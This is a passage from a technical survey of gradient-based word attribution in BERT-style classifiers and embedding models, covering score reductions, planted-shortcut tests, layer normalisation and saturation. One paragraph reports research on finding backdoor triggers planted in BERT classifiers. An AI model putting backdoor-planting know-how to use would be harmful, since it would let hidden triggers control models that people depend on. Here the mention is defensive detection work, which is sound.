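The rules differ most for long and rare words, which BERT splits into the most pieces. Suppose all words matter equally and every piece has a score of 1. A surname split into five pieces then scores 5 with the sum, 2.2 with the joint length, and 1 with the mean or the maximum, while a one-piece word scores 1 with every rule. Real scores are noisy, though, so the maximum still favours long words somewhat. With normally distributed noise, the largest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the typical score.

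The mean has the opposite problem. If one of the three pieces of "ailments" scores 6 and the other two score 0, the word gets 2. Such cases may be common. *DePass* (2025) reports that, with its own attribution method, scores can be uneven across the pieces of a word, and that a high score on one piece may mark the point where the model recognises the whole word.

For gradient-times-input, summing the scores of a word's pieces is the right choice, because the first-order effect of scaling all their embeddings together is the sum of the separate effects. For the L2 norm, the safest choice seems to be either the square root of the sum of the pieces' squared norms or the largest of their norms. It is better to compute each piece's norm before combining, because adding the gradient vectors first lets opposite gradients cancel. Two pieces with gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ would then give the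 word a score of zero even though the target is sensitive to both.

The choice may matter little for broad conclusions. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) found the same overall trend with the sum and the maximum, but it combined token scores across whole worked examples in a prompt, where differences between single words tend to disappear. A list of the top ten words in a collection full of names and technical terms is more sensitive to the choice. A simple check is to rank the words under two rules and see whether the words that change position are mostly those with many pieces.

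### A test with planted words

It is hard to say which reduction is best when nobody knows which words the model uses. Bastings and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, got round this by training classifiers to rely on words that they had planted themselves. They modified three English datasets, each with two classes:

- SST2, single sentences from film reviews, about 20 tokens long
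- IMDB, full film reviews, about ten times as long
- Toxicity, comments from Wikipedia, of which 9% are toxic

The planted words were new vocabulary entries, such as "#0" and "#1", so they had no earlier meaning. Three kinds of shortcut tied these words to a label. In the first, a single word decided the label, with "#0" for one class and "#1" for the other. The second used the same words, but they counted only if another special word appeared in the same text. In the third, the order of the words decided the label, with "#0" before "#1" for one class and the reverse order for the other.

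To build a training set, they copied examples from the original data, inserted the planted words at random positions, and gave each copy the label that the shortcut prescribed. They then added the copies to the original examples, making each dataset 20% larger. For the two shortcuts that need a pair of words, they also inserted just one of the words into some ordinary examples and left the label unchanged, so a classifier couldn't succeed by relying on either word alone.

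They then checked that the classifiers used the shortcuts. On test sets in which every text contained a shortcut, the BERT classifiers trained on the modified data were right at least 99.7% of the time. Classifiers trained on the original data got 50% on the same texts, which is chance, so nothing else in those texts indicated the label. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. The planted words must therefore be the most important ones, and a good score should rank them highest.

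The measure was precision at $k$, the share of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens that are planted words, where $k$ is the number of words in the shortcut (one or two). The table gives the range across the three datasets for each kind of shortcut. The LSTM is an older recurrent network that Bastings and colleagues tested alongside BERT.

| Model and score | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
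|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, L1 or L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, mean | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.41–0.44 |
| BERT, product | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| LSTM, L2 norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM, mean | 0.25–0.59 | 0.23–0.48 | 0.20–0.60 |
| LSTM, product | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |

On BERT, the norms scored nearly perfectly, whether the target was the classifier's raw score or its probability. Their lowest score was 0.87, for a word in context in IMDB's long reviews. The mean and the product missed more than half of the planted words on most datasets. Integrated gradients scored from 0.10 to 0.99, depending on its settings.

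On the LSTM, the order largely reversed. The product beat the L2 norm in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, tied in one and lost in one. With two-word shortcuts, the L2 norm scored about 0.5, the score for finding only one word of each pair. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this. A recommendation for one architecture may therefore be wrong for another.

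The pattern of the mean's failure on BERT fits the argument about layer normalisation. Suppose that a planted word gives the mean a large value that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The word will then rank first half the time and last half the time, so precision will be a little under 0.5. To include every planted word, a reader would have to go halfway down the ranking on average for one word and three quarters of the way for two, a ratio of 1.5. Bastings and colleagues recorded depths of 132 tokens for one word and 203 for a word in context on IMDB, 48 and 70 on Toxicity, and 12 and 21 on SST2. With the norms, the depths were 1 and 2 on all three datasets.

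A poor choice of reduction can thus make a sound gradient look useless. Bastings and colleagues cite a study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues that used the mean to look for single planted words in SST2 and found only 12–13% of them. Bastings and colleagues blame the mean, but they found 41% when they tested it themselves, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Each result in this test comes from a single training run of a two-class classifier, and none comes from an embedding model. A planted word is also an extreme case, because it determines the label alone or with one other word, while an embedding usually depends on many words. Each planted word was a single vocabulary entry, so the test doesn't show how to combine the scores of a word split into several pieces.

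Some shortcuts are weaker. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, inserted actors' names into 0.3% of the film reviews used to train a GPT-2 classifier, with one name always in positive reviews and another always in negative ones. Putting the misleading name into test reviews cut accuracy by 33 percentage points on average, so the classifier relied on the names, but only partly. The study did not test gradient norms on these names, and it is still unknown how the norms would rank a word with this partial influence.

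### Other evidence on norms, means and products

The closest thing to a replication comes from security research. In a backdoor attack, someone secretly trains a classifier to give a chosen label whenever a trigger appears in the text. He et al. tried to find the triggers in BERT classifiers using only the L2 norm of the gradient. When the triggers were rare strings such as "cf" and "mn", 94.2% to 98.5% of the highest-scoring tokens across three datasets were triggers, compared with 35.5% to 60.6% for a score based on attention weights. This agrees well with the planted-word test, and two of the three datasets were new.

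When the trigger was a whole inserted sentence, such as "I watched this movie", the L2 norm's precision fell to between 59.8% and 76.2%. The classifier may detect the sentence from only two or three of its words, so the lower precision isn't necessarily an error.

He and colleagues also found, by accident, that deleting the three highest-scoring tokens from every SST-2 sentence without a trigger lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 75.8%. Deleting the three tokens with the most attention lowered it to 84.2%. The L2 norm evidently gives high scores to words that matter in ordinary reviews too. They did not compare this with deleting three random tokens, which would also do some damage to a short sentence.

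Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues had compared the reductions earlier, in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), on three datasets with BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network. They masked tokens from the highest score down, compared the scores with words that people had marked as important, and measured how consistent the scores were across models and texts. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021), a thesis that reprints the results, reports that the L2 norm of the separate products $g_k x_k$ did best for BERT, followed by other gradient scores reduced with the L2 norm. Averaging the separate products was among the worst choices. This is also evidence against the ordinary product, because it ranks tokens exactly as the average does.

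Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used translations as a test, reasoning that a multilingual classifier should rely on matching words in a sentence and its translation. They correlated the scores of aligned words between English and four other languages. The correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are the same, was 0.72 for the length of the separate products, 0.06 for their mean, and about 0.57 for both the L1 and L2 norms of the gradient.

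That test measures consistency, which is a weaker property than faithfulness. The length of the activation vectors in one of the model's layers scored 0.70, higher than either gradient norm, although it involves neither a gradient nor a target. A score can evidently agree across languages just because it reflects the word itself, regardless of how the classifier uses the word.

All of this evidence comes from classifiers, and the results for embedding models are less consistent. In the masking test that Randl and colleagues ran on two retrievers, the plain gradient beat the product for DRAGON. For Arctic Embed 2, the plain gradient lost to the product and did worse than a random order. This may be partly because some words raise a similarity and others lower it. A norm gives a high score even to a word that lowers the similarity, and masking that word early raises the similarity, which counts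 against the norm in this test. On present evidence, the L2 norm is the best first choice for finding which words an embedding is sensitive to, but nobody has shown that it finds the words responsible for a similarity as reliably as it finds planted words in a classifier.

### The length of the input vector

The product contains the factor $\lVert x \rVert_2$, the length of the input vector, which is informative even without a gradient. In *NormXLogit*, Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025) ranked tokens by this length alone, then masked a growing share of them, starting with the highest-ranked. On three classification tasks (SST-2, MNLI and QNLI), they measured how far BERT's confidence in its original answer fell, so a larger drop is better. On the fourth task, STS-B, which asks for a similarity rating for two sentences, they measured how well the ratings still matched human ones after masking,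 so a weaker match is better.

| Ranking of tokens (BERT) | SST-2 ↑ | MNLI ↑ | QNLI ↑ | STS-B ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.245 | 0.361 | 0.273 | 0.457 |
| Length of input vector | 0.311 | 0.393 | 0.304 | 0.321 |
| Gradient norm | 0.331 | 0.460 | 0.360 | 0.374 |
| Gradient times input | 0.339 | 0.456 | 0.364 | 0.358 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.367 | 0.466 | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| NormXLogit | 0.423 | 0.556 | 0.402 | 0.281 |

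Length beat all three gradient methods on the similarity task but did worse than them on the classification tasks. Abbasi and colleagues also tested DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, and the language model Llama 2. Although length is a simple score, it beat random order in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task, and it beat every gradient method in four.

NormXLogit multiplies the length by a second number, found by applying the classifier's final layer to each token's last vector as if it were the vector for the whole text. An embedding model has no such layer, so only the length carries over directly. STS-B is the task most like what embedding models do, but BERT read both sentences together and produced a rating instead of embedding each sentence separately.

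Vector length works because rarer and more informative words have longer vectors, a finding by Oyama and colleagues that Abbasi and colleagues cite. The latter explain the STS-B result by its sentence pairs, which are short and often start alike, so a less common word near the end tends to determine how similar they are.

However, a word's vector in the vocabulary table has the same length in every text and for every target. Ranking words by this length is like ranking them by rarity, and it can't explain why a document matched a particular query. The first layer normalisation also rescales every token's input vector, so the model doesn't receive the length directly. A longer word vector only gives the word more weight relative to the position and segment vectors added to it.

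Any score that multiplies the gradient by the input therefore combines the gradient's response to this text and target with a general bias toward rare words. Such a score can do well in a masking test even if the gradient adds little. The gradient-times-input row in the table is especially vulnerable to this because Abbasi and colleagues summed the absolute values of the separate products, so positive and negative terms cannot cancel to offset a long input vector. A fair comparison would rank the tokens by $\lVert x \rVert_2$ alone and report the result next to the product's. If the two do equally well, the comparison gives no evidence that the gradient is useful. Another check is to recompute the scores for the same document with several queries, because the part of the ranking that comes from vector length will not change.

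## What the sign of a score means and how layer normalisation affects it

In BERT-style models, it is often wrong to read a positive gradient-times-input score as a sign that a word supports the target and a negative one as a sign that it counts against it, although gradient times input is the usual choice for telling the two apart. This reading fails partly because three different quantities have a sign, and partly because layer normalisation removes most of what the product is supposed to measure.

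### Three quantities with a sign

The sign of a single gradient coordinate means nothing by itself. If we flip the sign of coordinate 17 in every input vector and flip it back before the first layer, the model gives every text the same embedding, but the derivative with respect to that coordinate changes sign at every token.

The product $g_i \cdot x_i$ survives that change. If it is positive, making the token's whole vector slightly longer would raise the target.

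Most users think of a score as a contribution relative to a baseline, which is the target's value with the word minus its value with some replacement. The sign of this difference depends on the replacement. In "a good film", "good" contributes positively to a favourable rating if the replacement is "dull" and negatively if it is "superb".

A contribution and a product can have opposite signs. Suppose the input is a single number $t$ and the target is $f(t) = 4t - t^2$. The target is 0 at the baseline $t = 0$ and 3 at $t = 3$, so the contribution is +3. But the slope at $t = 3$ is −2, so the product is −6. The signs differ because the target rises until $t = 2$ and then falls, and the product uses only the slope at $t = 3$.

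### A sign belongs to a target

If the target is $a \cdot u$, the product can be written as

$$g_i \cdot x_i = a \cdot (J_i x_i).$$

The vector $J_i x_i$ is the direction in which the embedding moves as the token's vector gets longer. It doesn't depend on the second text, which enters only through $a$. In the document "cheap hotels in Paris", the word "Paris" may move the embedding towards the query "what to see in Paris" and away from "cheap hotels in Rome". Its score is then positive for the first query and negative for the second. A document therefore has "negative words" only relative to a particular target. The norm of the whole Jacobian has no sign because it doesn't involve a direction $a$.

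The sign of a score is useful for telling which way a word pushes the output. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) looked for bias in a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. The target was the classifier's positive output minus its negative output, and the paper collected the signed scores of people's names in film reviews. It found no consistent difference between male and female names. But "lee", "barry" and "coen" were among the names that pushed hardest towards a positive rating, while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" pushed hardest towards a negative one. Magnitudes alone would not have separated these two groups. Signed scores can also add up to the target's value, which makes it possible to say, for example, that a word contributed a third of it.

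The case for magnitudes is that many users only want to know which words the target depends on. A word that strongly lowers a similarity is important in that sense, but it comes last when words are sorted from most positive to most negative. Signed scores can also cancel when averaged over documents. In the planted-word test on BERT, the product missed many words that the norms found. Taking the product's absolute value fixes the sorting, but it doesn't help if the product is close to zero.

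### Why the product vanishes

In symbols, and leaving out the learned scale and offset, layer normalisation turns a token's vector $x$ into

$$y = \frac{x - \bar x}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \epsilon}},$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean of the coordinates and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Ignore $\epsilon$ for a moment and multiply $x$ by a positive number $c$. The numerator and the denominator both grow by the factor $c$, so $y$ stays the same, and so does everything the model computes from it. Hence $f(cx) = f(x)$ for every $c$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ gives

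$$g \cdot x = 0 .$$

The gradient before the normalisation is at right angles to the vector. It need not be short, and its length can still be informative.

The backward pass shows where the missing part goes. Let $h$ be the gradient with respect to $y$ and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of $x$. Then

$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left[\, h - \overline{h} - y\,\overline{(h \odot y)} \,\right],$$

where a bar denotes the average over coordinates and $h \odot y$ is the list of products $h_k y_k$. Subtracting $\overline{h}$ takes out the effect of shifting all coordinates together, and the last term takes out the effect of stretching the vector.

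Take $x = (3, 1, -1, -3)$, which has mean 0 and variance 5, and let the target be the first coordinate of $y$, so that $h = (1, 0, 0, 0)$. The average of $h$ is 0.25, and the last term in the bracket is $(0.45, 0.15, -0.15, -0.45)$. The gradient before normalisation is therefore

$$g = \frac{(0.3,\,-0.4,\,-0.1,\,0.2)}{\sqrt 5}, \qquad g \cdot x = \frac{0.9 - 0.4 + 0.1 - 0.6}{\sqrt 5} = 0 .$$

Its length is 0.245. The target's value, $3/\sqrt5 = 1.342$, comes entirely from this one token, yet the product gives the token a score of zero.

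With $\epsilon$ included, the product is not exactly zero. Ali and colleagues proved that

$$g \cdot x = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) h \cdot y .$$

BERT sets $\epsilon$ to $10^{-12}$ by default. Even if the variance of an input vector were only 0.001, the product before the normalisation would be a billionth of the product after it. Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are larger than that, so the sign of the score would be nearly random. Ali and colleagues define the mean and variance over tokens instead of over one token's coordinates. The algebra is the same, but BERT's version makes the product vanish for each token separately.

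### The word against its position

BERT's input vector $x_i = w_i + p_i + s_i$ goes straight into the first normalisation, and its word, position and segment parts all share the gradient $g_i$. Since $g_i \cdot x_i \approx 0$,

$$g_i \cdot w_i \approx -\,g_i \cdot (p_i + s_i).$$

If "hate" gets a score of +0.4 from its word vector, its position and segment vectors together get −0.4, whatever the target. Making the word vector 1% longer has almost the same effect as making the other two about 1% shorter, because only their relative sizes matter after layer normalisation. So a positive score means that the target would rise if the word vector were larger relative to the other two. It doesn't measure the word's contribution to the target.

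We can split the example's $x$ into a word vector $(2, -1, 0, -1)$ and a position-plus-segment vector $(1, 2, -1, -2)$ to see how much the score depends on the choice of vector. The last column of the table is computed with the standard deviation treated as a constant during the backward pass, which is the remedy Ali and colleagues propose.

| Vector in the product | Ordinary gradient | Standard deviation held constant |
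|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.358 | 0.894 |
| Position plus segment | −0.358 | 0.447 |
| Whole input vector | 0 | 1.342 |
| Vector after normalisation | 1.342 | 1.342 |

With the ordinary gradient, the same token scores 0.358, 0 or 1.342 depending on which vector is used as the input, and all three scores are called "gradient times input". It is easy to pick one by accident in software. In Hugging Face's code for BERT, vectors that the user supplies through the `inputs_embeds` argument replace only the word vectors, while the embedding module outputs the sum after normalisation. A published score is hard to interpret unless the paper states which vector was used.

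RoBERTa, DistilBERT and MPNet, which many embedding models are built on, also normalise their input vectors immediately. The newer ModernBERT does too, but it handles positions later, inside attention, instead of adding position vectors to the input. The word vector is therefore the whole input, and its dot product with the gradient is close to zero. GPT-2 and the Llama models normalise inside each block, while a skip connection carries the unnormalised vector past that step, so for them this product need not be close to zero. An easy test for any model is to compute the cosine between the gradient and the input vector for a few tokens. If it is near zero for every token and every target, the vector almost certainly goes straight into a normalisation.

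Differentiating after the first normalisation avoids forcing each token's score to zero, but BERT normalises again at the end of the attention step. If all the token vectors are multiplied by 1.01 after the first normalisation, the vectors that reach the second also grow by about 1%, and the second normalisation cancels that growth. The target changes only because the biases (constants that the layers add) don't grow with the vectors and because the attention weights become slightly more uneven. Without these two effects, the scores of all the tokens would add up to exactly zero, so positive and negative scores would have to balance even in a text where every word supports the target.

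### The same problem at the output of an embedding model

An embedding model has one more step that ignores scale, the rescaling of the pooled vector $e$ to length one. For a cosine target, the derivative with respect to each final token vector is $(v - f u)/(n \lVert e \rVert)$. Multiplying by $h_i$, here the final vector of token $i$, and adding up gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^n h_i \cdot \frac{v - f u}{n \lVert e \rVert} = u \cdot v - f = 0 .$$

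The products at the top of the network sum to zero whether the similarity $f$ is 0.1 or 0.9. Holding the length $\lVert e \rVert$ constant changes the scores to $h_i \cdot v / (n \lVert e \rVert)$, which sum to $f$.

A token's score can change sign depending on whether the gradient calculation holds the length of the average vector constant. Suppose a text has two tokens with final vectors $(4, 2)$ and $(2, 6)$, and the second text's embedding is $v = (1, 0)$. The average of the token vectors is $(3, 4)$, its length is 5, and its cosine with $v$ is 0.6. With the length held constant, the tokens score 0.4 and 0.2, but the ordinary gradient gives 0.16 and −0.16. The negative score is correct about the effect of removing the second token, since dropping $(2, 6)$ from the average raises the cosine from 0.6 to 0.89. The score of 0.2 is also correct as a measure of that token's share of the original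 cosine.

It isn't obvious that one should hold the length constant for a cosine target. An ordinary signed score measures a token relative to the rest of its text, so it can be negative even for a token that points towards the second text, if it does so less directly than the others. Dividing the similarity into shares requires a constant length, but letting the length vary may be better for finding which words lower the similarity.

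### Treating the normalisers as constants

Ali and colleagues tested whether gradient times input satisfies conservation, the requirement that the scores add up to the network's output. They used the framework of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output's value back through the network, dividing each layer's share among that layer's inputs. Gradient times input fits into this framework, so they could check conservation layer by layer. They found that it fails in both layer normalisation and attention, and that the failure is worst in layer normalisation.

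An attention head's output at position $j$ is a weighted average, $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} x_i$, where the weights $p_{ij}$ come from matching scores $q_{ij}$ between queries and keys. Write $R$ for the product of a vector with its gradient, $x_i$ for the vectors that supply keys and values, and $x'_j$ for those that supply queries. If the matching scores and the vectors both average zero under the attention weights, then

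$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2 \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q, x) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

The values alone account for the whole output. The keys and the queries each add a covariance term, which gives the factor 2. That term is rarely zero, because the matching scores are computed from the $x_i$. Some heads therefore get too much weight in the explanation and others too little.

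The remedy is to treat the attention weights $p_{ij}$ and the denominator in layer normalisation as constants in the backward pass. In PyTorch, this means calling `detach()` on both and then computing gradient times input as usual. The model's predictions don't change, and on SST-2 an explanation took 0.012 seconds instead of 0.017. The scores then followed the classifier's output far more closely. Ali and colleagues attribute the small remaining gap to the biases, which contribute to the output but don't belong to any token. On a task with images of digits, the sums of the ordinary gradient-times-input scores were almost anticorrelated with the output.

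To test the rankings, they started from a text of only "unknown" tokens and restored the real ones, highest score first. The table gives the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Random | Ordinary product | Constant attention | Constant denominator | Both constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.673 | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SST-2 | 0.664 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
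| Tweets, emotion | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Tweets, hate | 0.640 | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 0.484 | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| MELD (dialogue) | 0.460 | 0.591 | 0.594 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
| SEMAINE (dialogue) | 0.432 | 0.529 | 0.544 | 0.593 | 0.606 |

Holding both constant did best on all seven text datasets and on two graph datasets. Holding only the denominator constant gives 79% to 98% of the improvement on text, so layer normalisation is the much larger problem. A second test removed tokens in order, starting with the smallest absolute score, and measured the squared change in the output, where lower is better. Holding both constant again did best, cutting the error from 2.10 to 1.56 on SST-2 and from 6.69 to 4.88 on the hate-speech tweets.

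The ordinary product scores well above random throughout. A rounding error would be very unlikely to do that, so Ali and colleagues probably took gradients with respect to the vectors after the first normalisation. Their text classifiers used only the embedding module of a trained BERT and reached 81.3% accuracy on SST-2, about ten points below a fully fine-tuned BERT. They did not test the gradient's norm, the simplest alternative, so their results show that the repaired product beats the ordinary one but not whether it beats the norm.

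### Against the norm

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) did include the norm in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They gave BERT 28,472 sentences with the verb masked. The target was the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one ("is" against "are", for example). The right answer depends on the verb's subject, which is usually one token in a sentence of about 30. Each sentence has at least one misleading noun of the opposite grammatical number between the subject and the verb. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. AttnLRP is a later variant that doesn't hold the attention weights constant.

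| Score | BERT-base | BERT-large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.241 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.365 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.283 |
| Rules of Ali and colleagues | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.884 |

On BERT, the repair more than doubles the product's success, but only to about the level the norm reaches without any repair. On the small version of GPT-2, the norm also beats the product, 0.592 to 0.262, but the rules of Ali and colleagues do better than both, at 0.738. On Llama, the norm does worse than the product and barely better than a random order.

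Arras and colleagues also tested the signs. They counted a token as correct if it was the subject and had a positive score, or if it was any other word and did not have a positive score. Random scores get 0.50 on this measure. On BERT-base, gradient times input got 0.497, AttnLRP 0.376 and the rules of Ali and colleagues 0.339. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure is flawed, because other words can also support the correct verb form. That seems right, but the signs remain unconfirmed. A better test would be whether the misleading nouns get negative scores.

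### Disagreement about attention

If attention is held constant, a word that matters mainly because it changes what other words attend to gets no credit for that effect, since queries and keys receive no score. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that Ali and colleagues merely leave out the difficult operations. *AttnLRP* divides the score at each multiplication equally between the attention weight and the value, then passes the weight's half back through the softmax (the step that turns matching scores into weights) to the queries and keys.

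This equal division has its own defect, because the scores partly reflect the order in which a programmer wrote the multiplications, even though that order doesn't change the function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. Computed as $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, it gives the three numbers scores of 6, 6 and 12. Computed as $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, it gives them 12, 6 and 6.

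You and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT-base on two film-review datasets and compared each method's scores with the change in the output when they masked one token at a time, which is a fairly direct check on signed contributions. On SST the average correlation was 0.52 for the rules of Ali and colleagues and 0.22 for AttnLRP, while on IMDB the averages were 0.26 and 0.25. Holding attention constant helped most in the middle and later layers. Before making the comparison, You and colleagues divided each text's scores by their sum, which reverses every sign when the sum is negative, so the figures may be unfair to methods whose scores don't add up to the output.

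AttnLRP thus finds a verb's subject more often, while the simpler rules agree better with masking on short reviews. The difference can also be negligible. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applies these methods to models of gene activity. In one model, replacing AttnLRP with the constant-attention rule left the ranking of genes nearly unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.999 for scores from the same cells and 0.946 for scores from all cells. For BERT, the case for holding the layer-normalisation denominator constant is much stronger than the case for either treatment of attention.

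### Position vectors and embedding models

Once the denominator is constant, the position vector gets a score of its own, 0.447 out of 1.342 in the worked example. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) proves that conservation fails if this score is ignored, and adds it to the token's score. On a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for film reviews, this reduced the error in a masking test from 7.63 to 6.52, and the position scores alone gave an error of 6.79. This is strong evidence that position scores contain information, but Llama applies positions inside attention, and the text experiments did not cover BERT's added position vectors. The method also sums only the positive parts, so its final scores can't show that a word counts against the target.

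In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) applied the rules of Ali and colleagues to BERT-based similarity models. They added a rule for GELU, the curved function inside BERT's fully connected layers, that treats the ratio of its output to its input as constant. They then trained a model to count the nouns that two sentences share, so that they knew which word pairs should score highly. Scores computed with these rules had an average cosine of 0.81 with the correct pattern, against 0.62 for scores computed with ordinary derivatives. Ordinary derivatives also did worse than comparing the final token vectors, which requires no derivatives and gave 0.67.

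This suggests that the repair works for text embeddings as well as classifiers, at least for a model trained on an artificial task. However, their derivation is for a dot product, so it does not show whether to hold the embedding's length constant when the target is a cosine.

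## Saturation: when a word that matters has a small gradient

Holding the denominator in layer normalisation constant fixes scores that the normalisation had cancelled. It doesn't help when the target has simply stopped responding to a word. Potts, in *Analysis methods in NLP*, illustrates this with a function of one input,

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x),$$

which rises until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the target is 1, and at $x = 0$ it is 0, so the input accounts for the whole value. But the slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero.

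Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, use "saturation" for a prediction function that flattens near the input. That alone doesn't identify a failure, because the function is also flat for a word that the model ignores, and such a word should score zero. A stricter definition has to mention the word's contribution. Let $b_i$ be a baseline vector for word $i$, meant to carry no information, and let $x_{-S}$ be the text after baselines have replaced the words in a set $S$. Word $i$ is saturated if, for some set $S$ of other words (possibly empty),

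$$\lVert g_i \rVert \, \lVert x_i - b_i \rVert \;\ll\; \bigl| f(x_{-S}) - f(x_{-(S \cup \{i\})}) \bigr| .$$

The left side is the largest change possible under the first-order approximation when the word's vector moves to its baseline. The right side is the actual change. When $S$ is empty, the condition compares the gradient with the effect of removing the word alone. The definition also allows nonempty sets to cover words that duplicate each other, since removing one may change nothing until the others are removed too.

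### The argument against plain gradients

The argument assumes that a word's score should reflect its contribution to the target. On a plateau, the gradient is near zero however much the word contributed, so ranking words by gradient gives the wrong order.

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example from image classification. A network labelled a photograph "reflex camera" with probability 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out those regions, the probability rose to 0.9966. The gradient was clearly large at pixels that the classifier didn't need, although this doesn't prove that a plateau caused the mismatch.

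Whether a score should reflect contribution depends on what the user wants to know. Bastings and Filippova class the gradient as a measure of sensitivity, and by that standard a score of zero at $x = 2$ is correct. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue more generally that which of two attribution methods is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. The relevant axiom here, confusingly also called "sensitivity", requires a nonzero score for any feature that changes the prediction, and the gradient fails it.

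This defence works for the gradient norm as long as nobody presents the result as a list of contributions. It doesn't work for gradient times input, which people use to measure contribution and which is also zero at $x = 2$. It also doesn't work if the user wants to know what replacing a word would do, because a large step, such as the one from $x = 2$ to $x = 0.5$, would halve the target.

The gradient vanishes on a plateau only if the target is flat in every direction, and many plateaus are flat in only some. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, gradually brightened images from a blank baseline and found that the gradient's length stayed well above zero even where the class score had almost stopped rising. Flatness along one line limits only the gradient's component along that line. BERT's first layer normalisation creates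 an extreme case. Plateaus of this kind damage gradient-times-input scores much more than gradient-norm scores.

A small gradient doesn't prove there is a plateau, either. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied gradient estimates of how much each internal component of a language model matters. They found that a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers can nearly cancel. A small error in the estimate of one effect can then make the estimated total far too small.

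Saturation makes the word ranking wrong only if it shrinks some gradients in a text more than others, which depends on where in the network the flattening occurs. If every gradient shrinks by the same factor, the order of the words stays the same.

### Saturation at the output

A two-class classifier often converts a raw score $z$ into a probability with the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The chain rule gives

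$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\, \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i} .$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every word in a text, so it doesn't change how those words rank, but it does change how scores compare between texts. It is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, so a word in a text with $p = 0.5$ scores about 25 times as much as a word with the same effect on $z$ in a text with $p = 0.99$.

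Differentiating $z$ instead of $p$ removes the factor. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) recommend scoring $z$ for a similar reason in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, though their method measures differences from a baseline instead of slopes. If $z = x_1 + x_2$, their method gives $x_1$ a contribution of 0.5 to the probability at $(50, 0)$ but only 0.25 at $(100, 100)$, even though its contribution to $z$ has doubled.

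With more than two classes, the probability of class $t$ has the gradient

$$\nabla p_t = p_t \Bigl( \nabla z_t - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k \Bigr),$$

which generally points in a different direction from $\nabla z_t$. Switching from the probability to the raw score can therefore change the ranking of words as well as the size of their scores. Differentiating the log-odds, $\log \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$, removes the shrinkage and keeps the probability's ranking.

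An embedding model has no sigmoid at its output, but cosine similarity flattens too. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the two embeddings, so that $f = u \cdot v = \cos\theta$. The gradient with respect to the pooled vector $e$ is $n$ times the derivative that each final token vector receives:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e} = \frac{v - f u}{\lVert e \rVert}, \qquad \lVert v - f u \rVert^2 = 1 - 2f^2 + f^2 = \sin^2\theta .$$

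The gradient's length is therefore $\sin\theta / \lVert e \rVert$. Draganov, Vadgama and Bekkers (2024), in *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss*, give the same result and note that the gradient also vanishes when the two vectors point in opposite directions or when $e$ is very long. The length of $e$ may matter less for attribution, because a vector twice as long that responds twice as strongly to each word gives the same word scores.

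| Value of the output | Sigmoid: $p(1-p)$ | Cosine: $\sin\theta$, with $\lVert e \rVert = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
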